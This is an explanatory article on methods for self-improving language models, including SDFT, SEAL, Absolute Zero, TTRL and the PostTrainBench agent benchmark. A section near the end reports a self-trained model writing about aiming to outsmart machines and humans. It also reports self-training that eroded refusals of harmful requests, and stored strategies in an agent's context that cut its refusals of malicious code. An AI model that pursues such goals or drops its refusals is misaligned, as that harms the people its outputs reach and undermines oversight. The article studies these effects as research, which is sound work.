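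The comparison with SFT isn't quite even, because the SDFT teacher was given the article as well as the answer, and SDFT's advantage depended on having both. When the teacher had only the article, the score on direct questions was 75%. When it had only the answer, which is the information SFT had, the score was lower still, and SDFT did worse than SFT on this task.

### The price, and why a weak model makes a poor teacher

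SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and roughly four times as long, mainly because the student generates a response to every question. GRPO requires even more generation because it needs a group of responses to each question.

The student can also copy phrases that only make sense for the teacher. A teacher with an article in its prompt may begin its answer with "Based on the text", and the student sometimes does the same when its own prompt has no article. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevents this. Larger changes of style, such as getting a model that answers directly to write out its reasoning, are harder to teach with SDFT, probably because the teacher is the same model and doesn't naturally write that way either.

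The method relies on the teacher's ability to learn from its context. On the tool task, the 7-billion-weight model solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. A weaker model may learn too little from the demonstration for its probabilities to guide the student well. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points better with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion.

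The trained models stayed ahead of the original even when each had up to 128 attempts at a question, which suggests that SDFT taught them something new rather than only bringing out what they could already do. Part of what they learned came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model that wrote the chemistry demonstrations. The researchers kept only demonstrations with the correct final answer, and they have not yet tested SDFT with unreliable ones.

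## SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

In SDFT, people supply the demonstrations and choose the training procedure, which is the same for everything the model learns. SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lets the model make some of these choices by writing its own training text or picking its own training settings. The name stands for Self-Adapting LLMs (large language models). SEAL builds on test-time training, which temporarily changes a model's weights while the model works on a single problem.

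### Training on one puzzle at a time

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of puzzles that Chollet published in 2019, years before the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling in each enclosed shape. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

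Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained a separate LoRA for each puzzle, using only the examples in it. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Software sets one example aside as a practice question and keeps the others as examples. A puzzle with four examples gives four practice puzzles, or 24 counting the different orders of the other three.
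2. Software rotates, flips and recolours the practice puzzles to make more of them, up to 250.
3. The LoRA trains on all of these twice.
4. The model answers several rotated and flipped versions of the real puzzle. Software turns the answers back and submits the two most common, since ARC allows two attempts.

The model returns to its original weights before each new puzzle. The researchers tested the recipe on an 8-billion-weight Llama model that they had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles. It solved 18.3% of ARC's 400 public validation puzzles without the recipe and 47.1% with it, a gain that includes the effect of voting in the last step. With a model that another team had prepared for ARC, the recipe reached 53.0%, compared with an average of 60.2% for people.

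In tests, a smaller model solved 55% fewer puzzles without the rotated and recoloured variants, and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one LoRA. It solved 38% fewer when it trained on each pair of grids alone, without the other examples in its context. Test-time training therefore seems to work partly by making the model better at learning from its prompt.

The method also helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks. With ten examples in the prompt, a Llama model scored 50.5%, and test-time training on the same ten examples raised this to 57.8%. But on one task, working out whether a logical expression is true or false, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

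A hundred ARC puzzles took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics chip, about seven minutes each. Researchers still study how best to use such computing time, as in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026). In Akyürek and colleagues' work, people decided how to vary the puzzles and how fast and for how long the LoRA should learn, and used the same settings for every puzzle.

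### From a notice to an answer

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had the model make some of these decisions. They call its output a self-edit: text that specifies the training data for an update and sometimes the settings. In a discussion on the website of the software company Arize, also titled *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger described a typical self-edit as "Train me on these implications of the document I just read."

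Suppose the freight company issues this notice: "From 1 May, the Oslo depot (code 417) accepts only frozen goods. All other freight for Oslo goes to Drammen (code 422)." The model reads it, along with a request to list what follows from it. An invented self-edit might look like this:

- Depot 417 is in Oslo.
- Depot 417 no longer accepts furniture.
- Furniture for Oslo goes to Drammen.
- The code for Drammen is 422.

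Software treats each line as a separate training document, adds the original notice to the set, and trains a LoRA on it for ten passes. The model then gets the question "Where should a shipment of chairs for Oslo go?" without the notice in its context. If the update worked, it answers "Drammen".

The list reverses the notice's order, putting the code before the city. Lampinen and colleagues also had a model write such reversals, but they told it which kinds of inference to include, whereas SEAL rewards whatever text turns out to help.

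### Two loops

An inner loop applies a self-edit, and an outer loop trains the model to write better ones. Let C be the new material, SE the self-edit and θ the model's weights. The inner loop is ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

The updated model, with weights θ′, then takes a test τ on the material, without seeing C. The reward depends on the result:

r(SE, τ, θ) = 1 if training on SE improves the model's score on τ, and 0 otherwise

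For factual passages, Zweiger and colleagues used a stricter rule and rewarded only the best edit for each passage. One round of the outer loop went as follows:

1. The model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages.
2. Software trained a fresh copy of the model on each edit and tested it on questions about the passage. It did this three times per edit and averaged the scores, because training involves some chance.
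3. It kept the best of the five edits for each passage and discarded all the copies.
4. The original model trained on the 50 winning edits, which made it more likely to write similar ones.

If the five edits for the Oslo notice led to scores of 40%, 60%, 40%, 80% and 20%, the model would learn to imitate only the fourth. After the outer loop, the model writes self-edits differently, but it doesn't keep the facts from the practice passages, except any it happens to pick up from the winning edits.

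### Why the model imitates its best edits

The researchers first tried standard RL algorithms, including GRPO, but training was unstable. They settled on ReST-EM, a simpler method that generates several attempts, filters out the bad ones and trains the model on the rest with SFT.

SEAL differs from ordinary RL because the reward for a self-edit depends on the weights of the model that trains on it. The answer "20250403 means 4 March" is correct for the freight company whichever model writes it, but a self-edit that explains code 417 helps a model that doesn't know the code and does little for one that does. Scores from an earlier version of the model can therefore be out of date, so each round has to generate and test new edits with the current version.

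The weights also affect the reward in two ways, by determining which edits the model writes and how it responds to training on them. The second effect passes through an entire training run and a graded test, and there is no practical way to calculate how a small change in the original weights would alter the final score. Zweiger and colleagues ignore this second effect and treat each reward as a fixed number. With N passages and M edits for each, the gradient of the loss is then approximately

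−(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇ log p(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ)

Here p(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ) is the probability that the model writes edit j after reading passage i. Edits with a reward of 0 add nothing to the sum. The remaining terms are the gradient for ordinary SFT on the successful edits, apart from a constant factor. Filtering and imitating is therefore a basic policy gradient method, in the same family as GRPO. Unlike GRPO, it never pushes the model directly away from bad edits.

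### Answering questions without the passage

The factual test used SQuAD, a Stanford collection of short passages with questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, can understand these passages when they are in its context, but often can't answer the questions without them. The researchers tested it on 974 questions about 200 passages that they had kept out of the outer loop. In one version, they trained a fresh copy of the model on each passage. In the other, they trained a single copy on all 200 passages together, with five self-edits per passage.

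The table shows the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly without the passage. The right-hand column comes from the paper's first version, released in June 2025. The researchers later released a much expanded version, according to VentureBeat.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
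| Passage and self-edits, before RL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and self-edits, after RL (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. Adding self-edits that the model wrote before outer-loop training raised the score by 6.2 points, and outer-loop training raised it by another 7.3. Training on SEAL's self-edits scored 0.7 points higher than training on text from GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model, but that is a difference of only about seven questions. GPT-4.1 also had not been trained to write text for the model being fine-tuned.

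When the model learned all 200 passages together, the gain from RL shrank to 2.8 points. The five self-edits per passage may have covered more of the facts even before RL, leaving less to improve. The researchers suspect that the passages also interfered with one another during training.

The wording of the request for a self-edit mattered as much as RL did. The researchers tried five versions on single passages, again scoring the percentage of correct answers:

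| What the model had to write | Before RL | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Several rewrites of the passage | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Asking for a long list raised the score by 9.6 points without any RL, a larger gain than two rounds of RL produced with the original request. In one example from the paper, RL made the self-edits much longer and more detailed. Part of what the model learned from the outer loop was probably to write more, which it could already do when asked. But RL improved the results for every request, including those for long lists, so length doesn't explain the whole gain.

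There is little sign that the gains compound. With the original request, improvement slowed after two rounds. With the long list, the second round lowered the score slightly.

### Nineteen chosen puzzles

The second experiment returned to ARC, with a Llama model of only 1 billion weights. The self-edit was a short list of settings. The model could switch four kinds of puzzle variation on or off and choose whether to train on all the tokens or only the output grids, which gave 32 combinations. It also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the number of passes through the data. Software then made the variants and trained the LoRA, much as in Akyürek and colleagues' recipe.

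For the outer loop, the model filled in 15 forms for each of 11 puzzles. The researchers kept the forms that led to a correct answer and needed no more than 375 training steps. After one round of SFT on those forms, the model filled in five forms for each of eight new puzzles, 40 in all.

| Method | Success rate on the eight test puzzles |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 0% |
| Model's own settings, before RL | 20% |
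| Model's own settings, after RL (SEAL) | 72.5% |
| Settings chosen by people | 100% |

Most ARC puzzles were too hard for this small model, so Zweiger and colleagues selected 19 that it could solve after test-time training with good settings. The human settings scored 100% because of this selection. SEAL's 72.5% means that 29 of 40 forms worked on puzzles already known to be solvable with the right settings, so it is not comparable with scores on the full ARC test.

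The experiment also doesn't establish that the model adapted its settings to each puzzle. The researchers point out that they needed few training puzzles because one set of settings had worked for every puzzle in the earlier study. A model could do well by learning one good form and repeating it. Even so, the model had to discover a good form from the results of its own attempts, and the jump from 8 successful forms to 29 is large.

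### Forgetting, time and the need for questions

Nearly all these tests start each update from the same weights. A model that kept learning would have to apply one self-edit after another. Zweiger and colleagues simulated this with a series of eight updates, each on a new passage, and retested the model on the earlier passages after every update. Its performance on them gradually declined but never collapsed completely.

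The reward depends only on the current passage, so the outer loop does not select for edits that protect older knowledge. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for forgetting to the reward, whereas SDFT changes the update itself.

Testing edits is also slow. A verifier for freight dates can check an answer almost instantly, but SEAL has to fine-tune and test a model to score each edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages, five edits per passage and three runs per edit required 750 small training runs, which took about six hours on two H100 chips. Two rounds therefore used about 24 chip-hours for a 7-billion-weight model and 100 short passages. The ARC experiment took two to three hours on one chip, partly because of the limit on training steps.

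The outer loop also needs a test for each piece of material. SQuAD comes with about five questions and answers per passage, but a freight company's notices don't. Once the outer loop is finished, the model can write a self-edit for any new notice without a test, but the company wouldn't know whether that update had worked and couldn't use its own notices to train the model to write better edits.

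Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write the questions too, while it still has the text in its context. People would then not need to write tests, but if the model misread the notice, its questions could repeat the mistake in its training text. A system called Absolute Zero has a model set its own problems in a field where software can check the answers.

### Letting the model design its own lessons

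The table shows who made the main decisions in SEAL.

| Decision | Factual passages | ARC puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| What to learn | Researchers | Researchers |
| Training data | Model wrote it, in a format the researchers requested | Model chose from the researchers' list of variations |
| Learning rate and number of passes | Researchers | Model |
| Method of updating the weights | Researchers | Researchers |
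| Test and reward | Researchers | Researchers |

The model didn't decide whether to update or when to stop the outer loop. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gave the model more choices in the factual test. In this version, the model writes a template containing an instruction for turning any passage into training text and the settings for the update, then follows it.

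They tried this with and without an archive of earlier templates. With the archive, the model saw the two best and two worst templates so far, and their scores, before writing new ones. They started the archive with four templates from SEAL. They also reran two of SEAL's fixed requests, one for implications and one for rewrites. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on 200 test passages.

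| Rounds of training | Implications | Rewrites | Model's template, no archive | Model's template, with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 26.3 | 46.9 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 36.5 |

The model's best template beat SEAL's request for implications but not its request for rewrites. The template asked for paraphrases in several formats, such as bullet points and a table, followed by a list of implications. It was essentially a mixture of the two best templates that people had put in the archive, and no template the model wrote during training displaced those two.

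The 4.4% at the start came from a learning rate so high that training badly damaged the model. Two templates with the same fault then entered the archive as its worst entries, and the model chose lower rates afterwards. The archive helped the model avoid a bad mistake, but not find anything better than the human templates. Each score for the model's own templates depends on a single template used for all 200 passages, so some of the rise and fall may be luck.

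In both versions, the templates soon became nearly identical. By the fourth round, the model with the archive gave every template the same settings. Cheong and colleagues attribute this partly to training the model to imitate its most successful templates, the same method SEAL uses. A template that performs slightly better than the rest supplies most of the training examples, so the next round contains more templates like it and fewer alternatives. Without the archive, the model settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. One such template suggested lines like "Photosynthesis is like a factory producing energy", which are unlikely to help with questions about names and dates.

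The reruns of SEAL's own requests gave mixed results. With implications, training raised the score by 7.1 points, close to the 7.3 that Zweiger and colleagues found, although scores were much lower throughout the reruns. With rewrites, training lowered the score by 9.6 points, whereas it had raised it by 6.2 in the original experiment. The self-edits became shorter as the score fell. Cheong and colleagues think long rewrites give a model more chances to alter a fact by accident, so selecting the best ones may gradually favour shorter texts that omit information.

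Cheong and colleagues changed several parts of the original experiment. They used Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons before answering and had already been through extensive RL, but kept training settings that SEAL's researchers had tuned for Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model to imitate the two best edits per passage instead of one, and used a different model to grade the answers. They also left the original passage out of the training data, to measure the effect of the model's text alone. Training on the passage alone had barely helped in SEAL, but the passage may have supplied correct facts where the model's rewrites got them wrong. Repeating the new experiment with the passage included would test that explanation.

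## Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

SEAL's model wrote its own training text, but the researchers still needed questions with known answers to test whether the text helped. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes that need. Its model makes up problems about short computer programs written in Python, and software finds the correct answers by running the code.

### Three problems from one program

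Each problem has a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program takes an eight-digit freight date and returns the last two digits as a number. For the input "20250403", the output is 3. Hiding a different part gives a different kind of problem:

- Deduction: the model sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- Abduction: the model sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that fits. "20251403" would be as good as the original, because Python only checks that the program returns 3.
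- Induction: the model sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python tests it on further pairs that the model hasn't seen, so a program that just lists the known answers fails.

One model plays two roles, proposer and solver. A round of training goes as follows:

1. For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier problems and writes a new program and input, with instructions to make them different. For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description.
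2. Python runs the program. Software discards it if it crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver attempts the remaining problems, and Python checks its answers.
4. RL updates the weights, which both roles share.

The collection of problems grew from a single program that returned whatever it was given.

To score a new problem, the solver attempts it eight times. If s is the share of correct attempts, the proposer's reward is

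r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. Problems it always or never solves earn nothing, since they give the solver little to learn from. The formula gives the highest rewards to problems the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. One lucky guess is therefore enough for a problem to earn a high reward. The solver's own reward is 1 for a correct answer, and both roles get negative scores for badly formatted responses.

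### Gains in mathematics from problems about code

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, all human-written. They compared the results with those of models that other teams had trained by RL on human-written problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder is a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for programming. The table gives average scores, as percentages.

| Starting model and training | Human-written problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
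|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before RL | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| With Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| With SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| With Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before RL | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| With Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| With AceCoder (best version) | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The best Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher overall than the previous best, Open-Reasoner-Zero, but the two started from different models. When both started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero was ahead by 1.8 points. Human-written problems therefore still had an advantage, though a small one considering that Absolute Zero used none. Absolute Zero's version of Qwen2.5-7B also matched the 46.7% scored by Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, which had received far more training on prepared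 data.

Larger models gained more:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Three model sizes from one family are weak evidence of a trend. Llama-3.1-8B gained less than the smallest Qwen model, and training it on SimpleRL-Zoo's human-written problems raised its score slightly more than Absolute Zero did, to 20.5%.

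Some of the improvement probably came from elicitation, meaning that training drew out abilities the model already had. The 14-billion-weight Coder model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion one, 20.2% compared with 23.9%, which suggests that its score understated its ability. After training only on code, it reached 43.0%. In earlier experiments, Qwen models could improve at mathematics even with random rewards, partly because test problems had leaked into their pre-training. Leaked problems can't explain all of the improvement, since the same model solved none of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 before the training and six afterward, and that competition was held after Qwen2.5 came out.

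Zhao and colleagues tested how much it helps to train the model to set problems. In one version, the proposer still wrote problems but got no reward for writing good ones. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, this version scored 45.4% overall, compared with 46.8% for the full method, so most of the seven-point gain over the original model came from practice at solving problems. Removing the earlier examples from the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8%, perhaps because the problems became less varied. Training on deduction alone gave 43.3%.

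The model had more freedom than SEAL's because it wrote its own curriculum and needed no human-written tests. But people chose the three kinds of problem, the rewards and the RL algorithm, and the "zero" excludes the human writing and code used to pre-train the model.

### When the majority answer serves as the label

Python can't check the answer to most questions. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) uses the model's most common answer in place of the correct one. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common becomes the label. The model is then trained by GRPO on 32 of its responses, with a reward of 1 for those that match the label and 0 for the rest. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without their correct answers.

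Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. This model could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory, so Llama-3.1-8B is a safer guide to the method's effect. Its score rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024. The method doesn't always help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

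After training, the model was more accurate than its own majority vote had been before training, which one might have expected to be the limit. On a set of competition problems called AMC, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority answers. As the model improves, it produces better labels, and training on those labels improves it further.

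The same process can also make a model worse. Take a yes-or-no question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time, and draw five independent answers. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The label is therefore correct about 68% of the time. For a second question that the model answers correctly only 40% of the time, the label is correct about 32% of the time. Training makes the majority answer more likely, so accuracy will usually rise on the first question and fall on the second. If accuracy moves to 70% and 30%, the chances of a correct label become 84% and 16%, and the next round is even more likely to continue in the same direction. Eventually, the model may always answer the first question correctly and always give the same wrong answer to the second.

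Taking more samples makes this worse for the second question. With 101 answers instead of five, a model that is right 40% of the time gets the correct label only about 2% of the time. This can happen even when the model's average score is good, because a model that is right on 60% of questions overall may be wrong nearly every time on some of them. At the freight company, a model that usually reads 20250403 as 3 April would train itself to always read it that way.

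A wrong label does less harm when a question has many possible answers. Suppose the right answer is 7 and the model gives eight wrong answers, two of which are 3 while the others are all different. The most common answer, 3, becomes the label, so two wrong answers get a reward of 1, but the other six correctly get 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On a yes-or-no question, a wrong label makes every reward wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were. The second figure slightly overstates how good the rewards are for training, because training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and when the label is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong.

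Later papers describe the same failure. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining a larger share of the vote over successive rounds, and uses tools to check answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reducing dozens of responses to one label also discards information about minority answers, some of which may be right. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors each question during training for warning signs, such as how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes. These signs can be measured without knowing the correct answer, but a dominant answer may be right or wrong.

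It may help to start from a stronger model. *Learning on the Job* (2025) first trains a model with RL on relevant tasks from an existing collection, then applies majority voting to the target questions. With Qwen3-8B, the two steps together did better on the mathematics benchmarks than either step alone. This could be because the first step made the correct answer the majority on some questions where it had been in the minority.

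### Why checking has to be easier than answering

A model can judge its own work by majority voting, or by rereading each answer and deciding whether to accept it. Either way, self-training works only if the judgements contain information that the answers don't. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure this, which researchers now call the generation-verification gap. The method compares the quality of a model's answers before and after the model selects among them.

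Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right. If it accepts 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, 60% of the accepted answers are right. That is a gap of 20 points over the original 40%, and training on the accepted answers can improve the model. If it accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the accepted answers are still only 40% right, so checking has not helped. If it accepts a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, the gap is negative and training is likely to do harm.

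Song and colleagues measured the gap on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using several methods of checking answers. With one method, the relative gap was about zero for a Qwen-1.5 model with 0.5 billion weights and 3.4% for one with 72 billion. With another, it was 7.5% at 7 billion weights but −6.1% at 14 billion. So a bigger model isn't always better at selecting its own answers, and the result depends heavily on the checking method.

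The gap also limits how far self-training can go. As the model learns to produce the answers it would accept, it has less left to learn, unless its judgement improves too. Absolute Zero doesn't have this limit, because it checks answers by running Python, and the results don't depend on the model. Python is also well suited to checking this kind of problem, since finding an input that makes a program return a certain number may take many attempts, but checking one takes a single run.

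Facts are harder to check, because a model needs much the same knowledge to confirm that 417 is the code for Oslo as it does to give the code in the first place. *The Future of Facts* (2026) studies this gap between answering and checking for factual questions. For the freight company, checking the model's answers against a list of depots would work better than asking the model again.

### Does RL add ability?

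A verifier ensures that the rewards are correct, but researchers disagree about what a model learns from them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which shares several authors with Absolute Zero, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A problem counts as solved within k attempts if at least one is correct.

An invented example shows why this can change the result. Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL, it solves A on 80% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on the first attempt has risen from 6% to 40%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve A and have a 92% chance of solving B (1 − 0.98¹²⁸), while the trained model can solve only A.

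The researchers found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight model without RL solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than the same model with RL. In another experiment, RL raised the first-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but steadily lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

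With enough attempts, a model might reach the right number by faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25. Programs are also hard to get right by chance, because they have to pass a set of tests. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that the base model already contained all the reasoning of the trained one. The researchers checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, but only for two problems.

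By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that RL can take a model beyond its base model if the training problems follow a planned sequence, or curriculum. Solutions from outside can also extend what a model can solve. The original study itself found this when it trained models on a stronger model's solutions, and models trained with SDFT, which learns from demonstrations, kept their lead over 128 attempts. Such solutions can give a model a correct example to learn from even when all its own attempts fail.

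Absolute Zero is a less clear case. It gets no solutions from outside, and a problem that the solver never solves earns no reward for either role. But its problems change as the model improves, unlike the fixed collections used to train most of the models in the study. Learning to solve one kind of problem reliably might bring a harder kind within reach. Zhao and colleagues' main results come from a single attempt at each test problem, so we can't tell from them whether this happened. Comparing the models before and after training, with several hundred attempts per problem, would be a better test.

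RL can be very useful to a user who needs a correct answer the first time, even if it adds no new ability. Whether it adds new ability matters more for self-improvement, because a model that only becomes more reliable at what it can already do will eventually run out of things to learn.

### What happened to safety

Neither the proposer's reward nor the solver's depends on whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues noticed a possible problem when the version based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and found several such passages. A strange sentence from a small model isn't good evidence that it has a goal, but the researchers concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

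In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the effect more systematically. They compared the released Absolute Zero models, which have 7 and 14 billion weights, with their starting models. The tests included HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and, for the Coder models, RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for malicious programs. Every model was less safe after self-training. The researchers also repeated the training on two 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

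The self-generated problems contained nothing openly harmful, so the most likely explanation is a form of forgetting. A further round of safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

These Absolute Zero models started from base models without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so they are an imperfect guide to how a finished assistant would change. But Shao and colleagues found a similar decline in an instruction-tuned 70-billion-weight Llama model after it was trained on planning tasks in environments generated by a language model. An agent for operating computers also began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused, and stopped avoiding phishing websites, after training on tasks that became harder as it improved. Because the tests compare each model with its own starting point, they can't show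 whether self-set problems do more damage than human-written ones would.

A model can also become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B save strategies from ordinary programming tasks, then put those strategies in its context and asked it for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the model to treat the strategies as references rather than rules raised the rate to 66.9%.

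## PostTrainBench: agents given ten hours to train a small model

In Absolute Zero, people still chose the training method and the rewards, but PostTrainBench leaves nearly all such decisions to an agent. The agent trains a smaller model rather than itself, so the benchmark measures the agent's skill at fine-tuning.

### The task and its rules

In *PostTrainBench*, an agent gets a base model, the name of a test, and ten hours on a computer with one H100 chip. The base model is one of four, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights: Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. Each model is paired with each of seven tests, for a total of 28 jobs. The agent has internet access but no starter code, training data or suggested settings, and it can't ask anyone for help. It has to find data, write and run the training programs, and leave a finished model in a folder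 before the time is up.

The agent can run the test on its model as often as it likes, but it may not train on the test questions or answers, change the testing script, or submit a different model, such as the official instruction-tuned version of the one it was given. After each run, a judge agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex reads the first agent's code and looks for test data or a different model. If it finds a violation, the run gets the score of the untrained base model.

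The overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests. The weight of test i is

wᵢ = 1 / (score of official modelsᵢ − score of base modelsᵢ)

divided by the sum of all seven weights. On BFCL, a test of function calling, the official models scored 85.0% and the base models 1.5%, a gap of 83.5 points. On the science questions in GPQA, the gap was only 27.7 points, so one point on GPQA counts three times as much as one point on BFCL. With these weights, closing the whole gap on any of the tests adds the same amount to the overall score, about 6.2 points.

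### One run from start to finish

The researchers published a condensed log of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions from descriptions. It went as follows:

1. The agent wrote a seven-item plan, checked the clock and the chip, and tested the base model on 20 problems. The model solved none of them.
2. The agent searched the web for a public collection of programming exercises and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. The script removed any training example that contained one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval.
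3. It began training on 203,178 examples, with two passes through the data. After 5 hours and 43 minutes the job was 38% complete, and it timed out.
4. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass. This time the training finished.
5. The new model failed to load. The agent worked out that a settings file was missing, because Gemma 3 also handles images, and downloaded it. The model then scored 28.7% on 150 problems.
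6. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again on up to 30,000 examples. The score rose to 37.3%, and it submitted this version.

The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the calls to Opus 4.5 cost $4.62.

The job that timed out used more than half of the available time. At its speed, it would have needed almost 15 hours, which the agent could have found out by timing the first few minutes. Still, the agent recovered well and fixed an obscure loading error without help. It also achieved something that prompting had not, since the untrained Gemma model solved only 0.5% of HumanEval when the researchers put worked examples in its prompt.

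### How much a prompt could do

On average, prompting did much better than that. The table shows results from March 2026, as percentages averaged over the four base models. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, had the highest overall score of any agent.

| Test | Weight in the average | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
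| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 22.7 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 22.5 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 18.4 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10.6 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9.4 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 9.0 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
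| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Training by Opus 4.6 raised the base models' average score by 15.7 points. Putting examples in the prompt raised it by 10.6 points, about two thirds as much, without any training. Only five agents scored above the 18.1% that the base models reached with examples. If we leave out BFCL and keep the other benchmarks' relative weights, the base models did slightly better with examples than after training by Opus 4.6, although penalties for rule-breaking may have lowered the agent's programming score.

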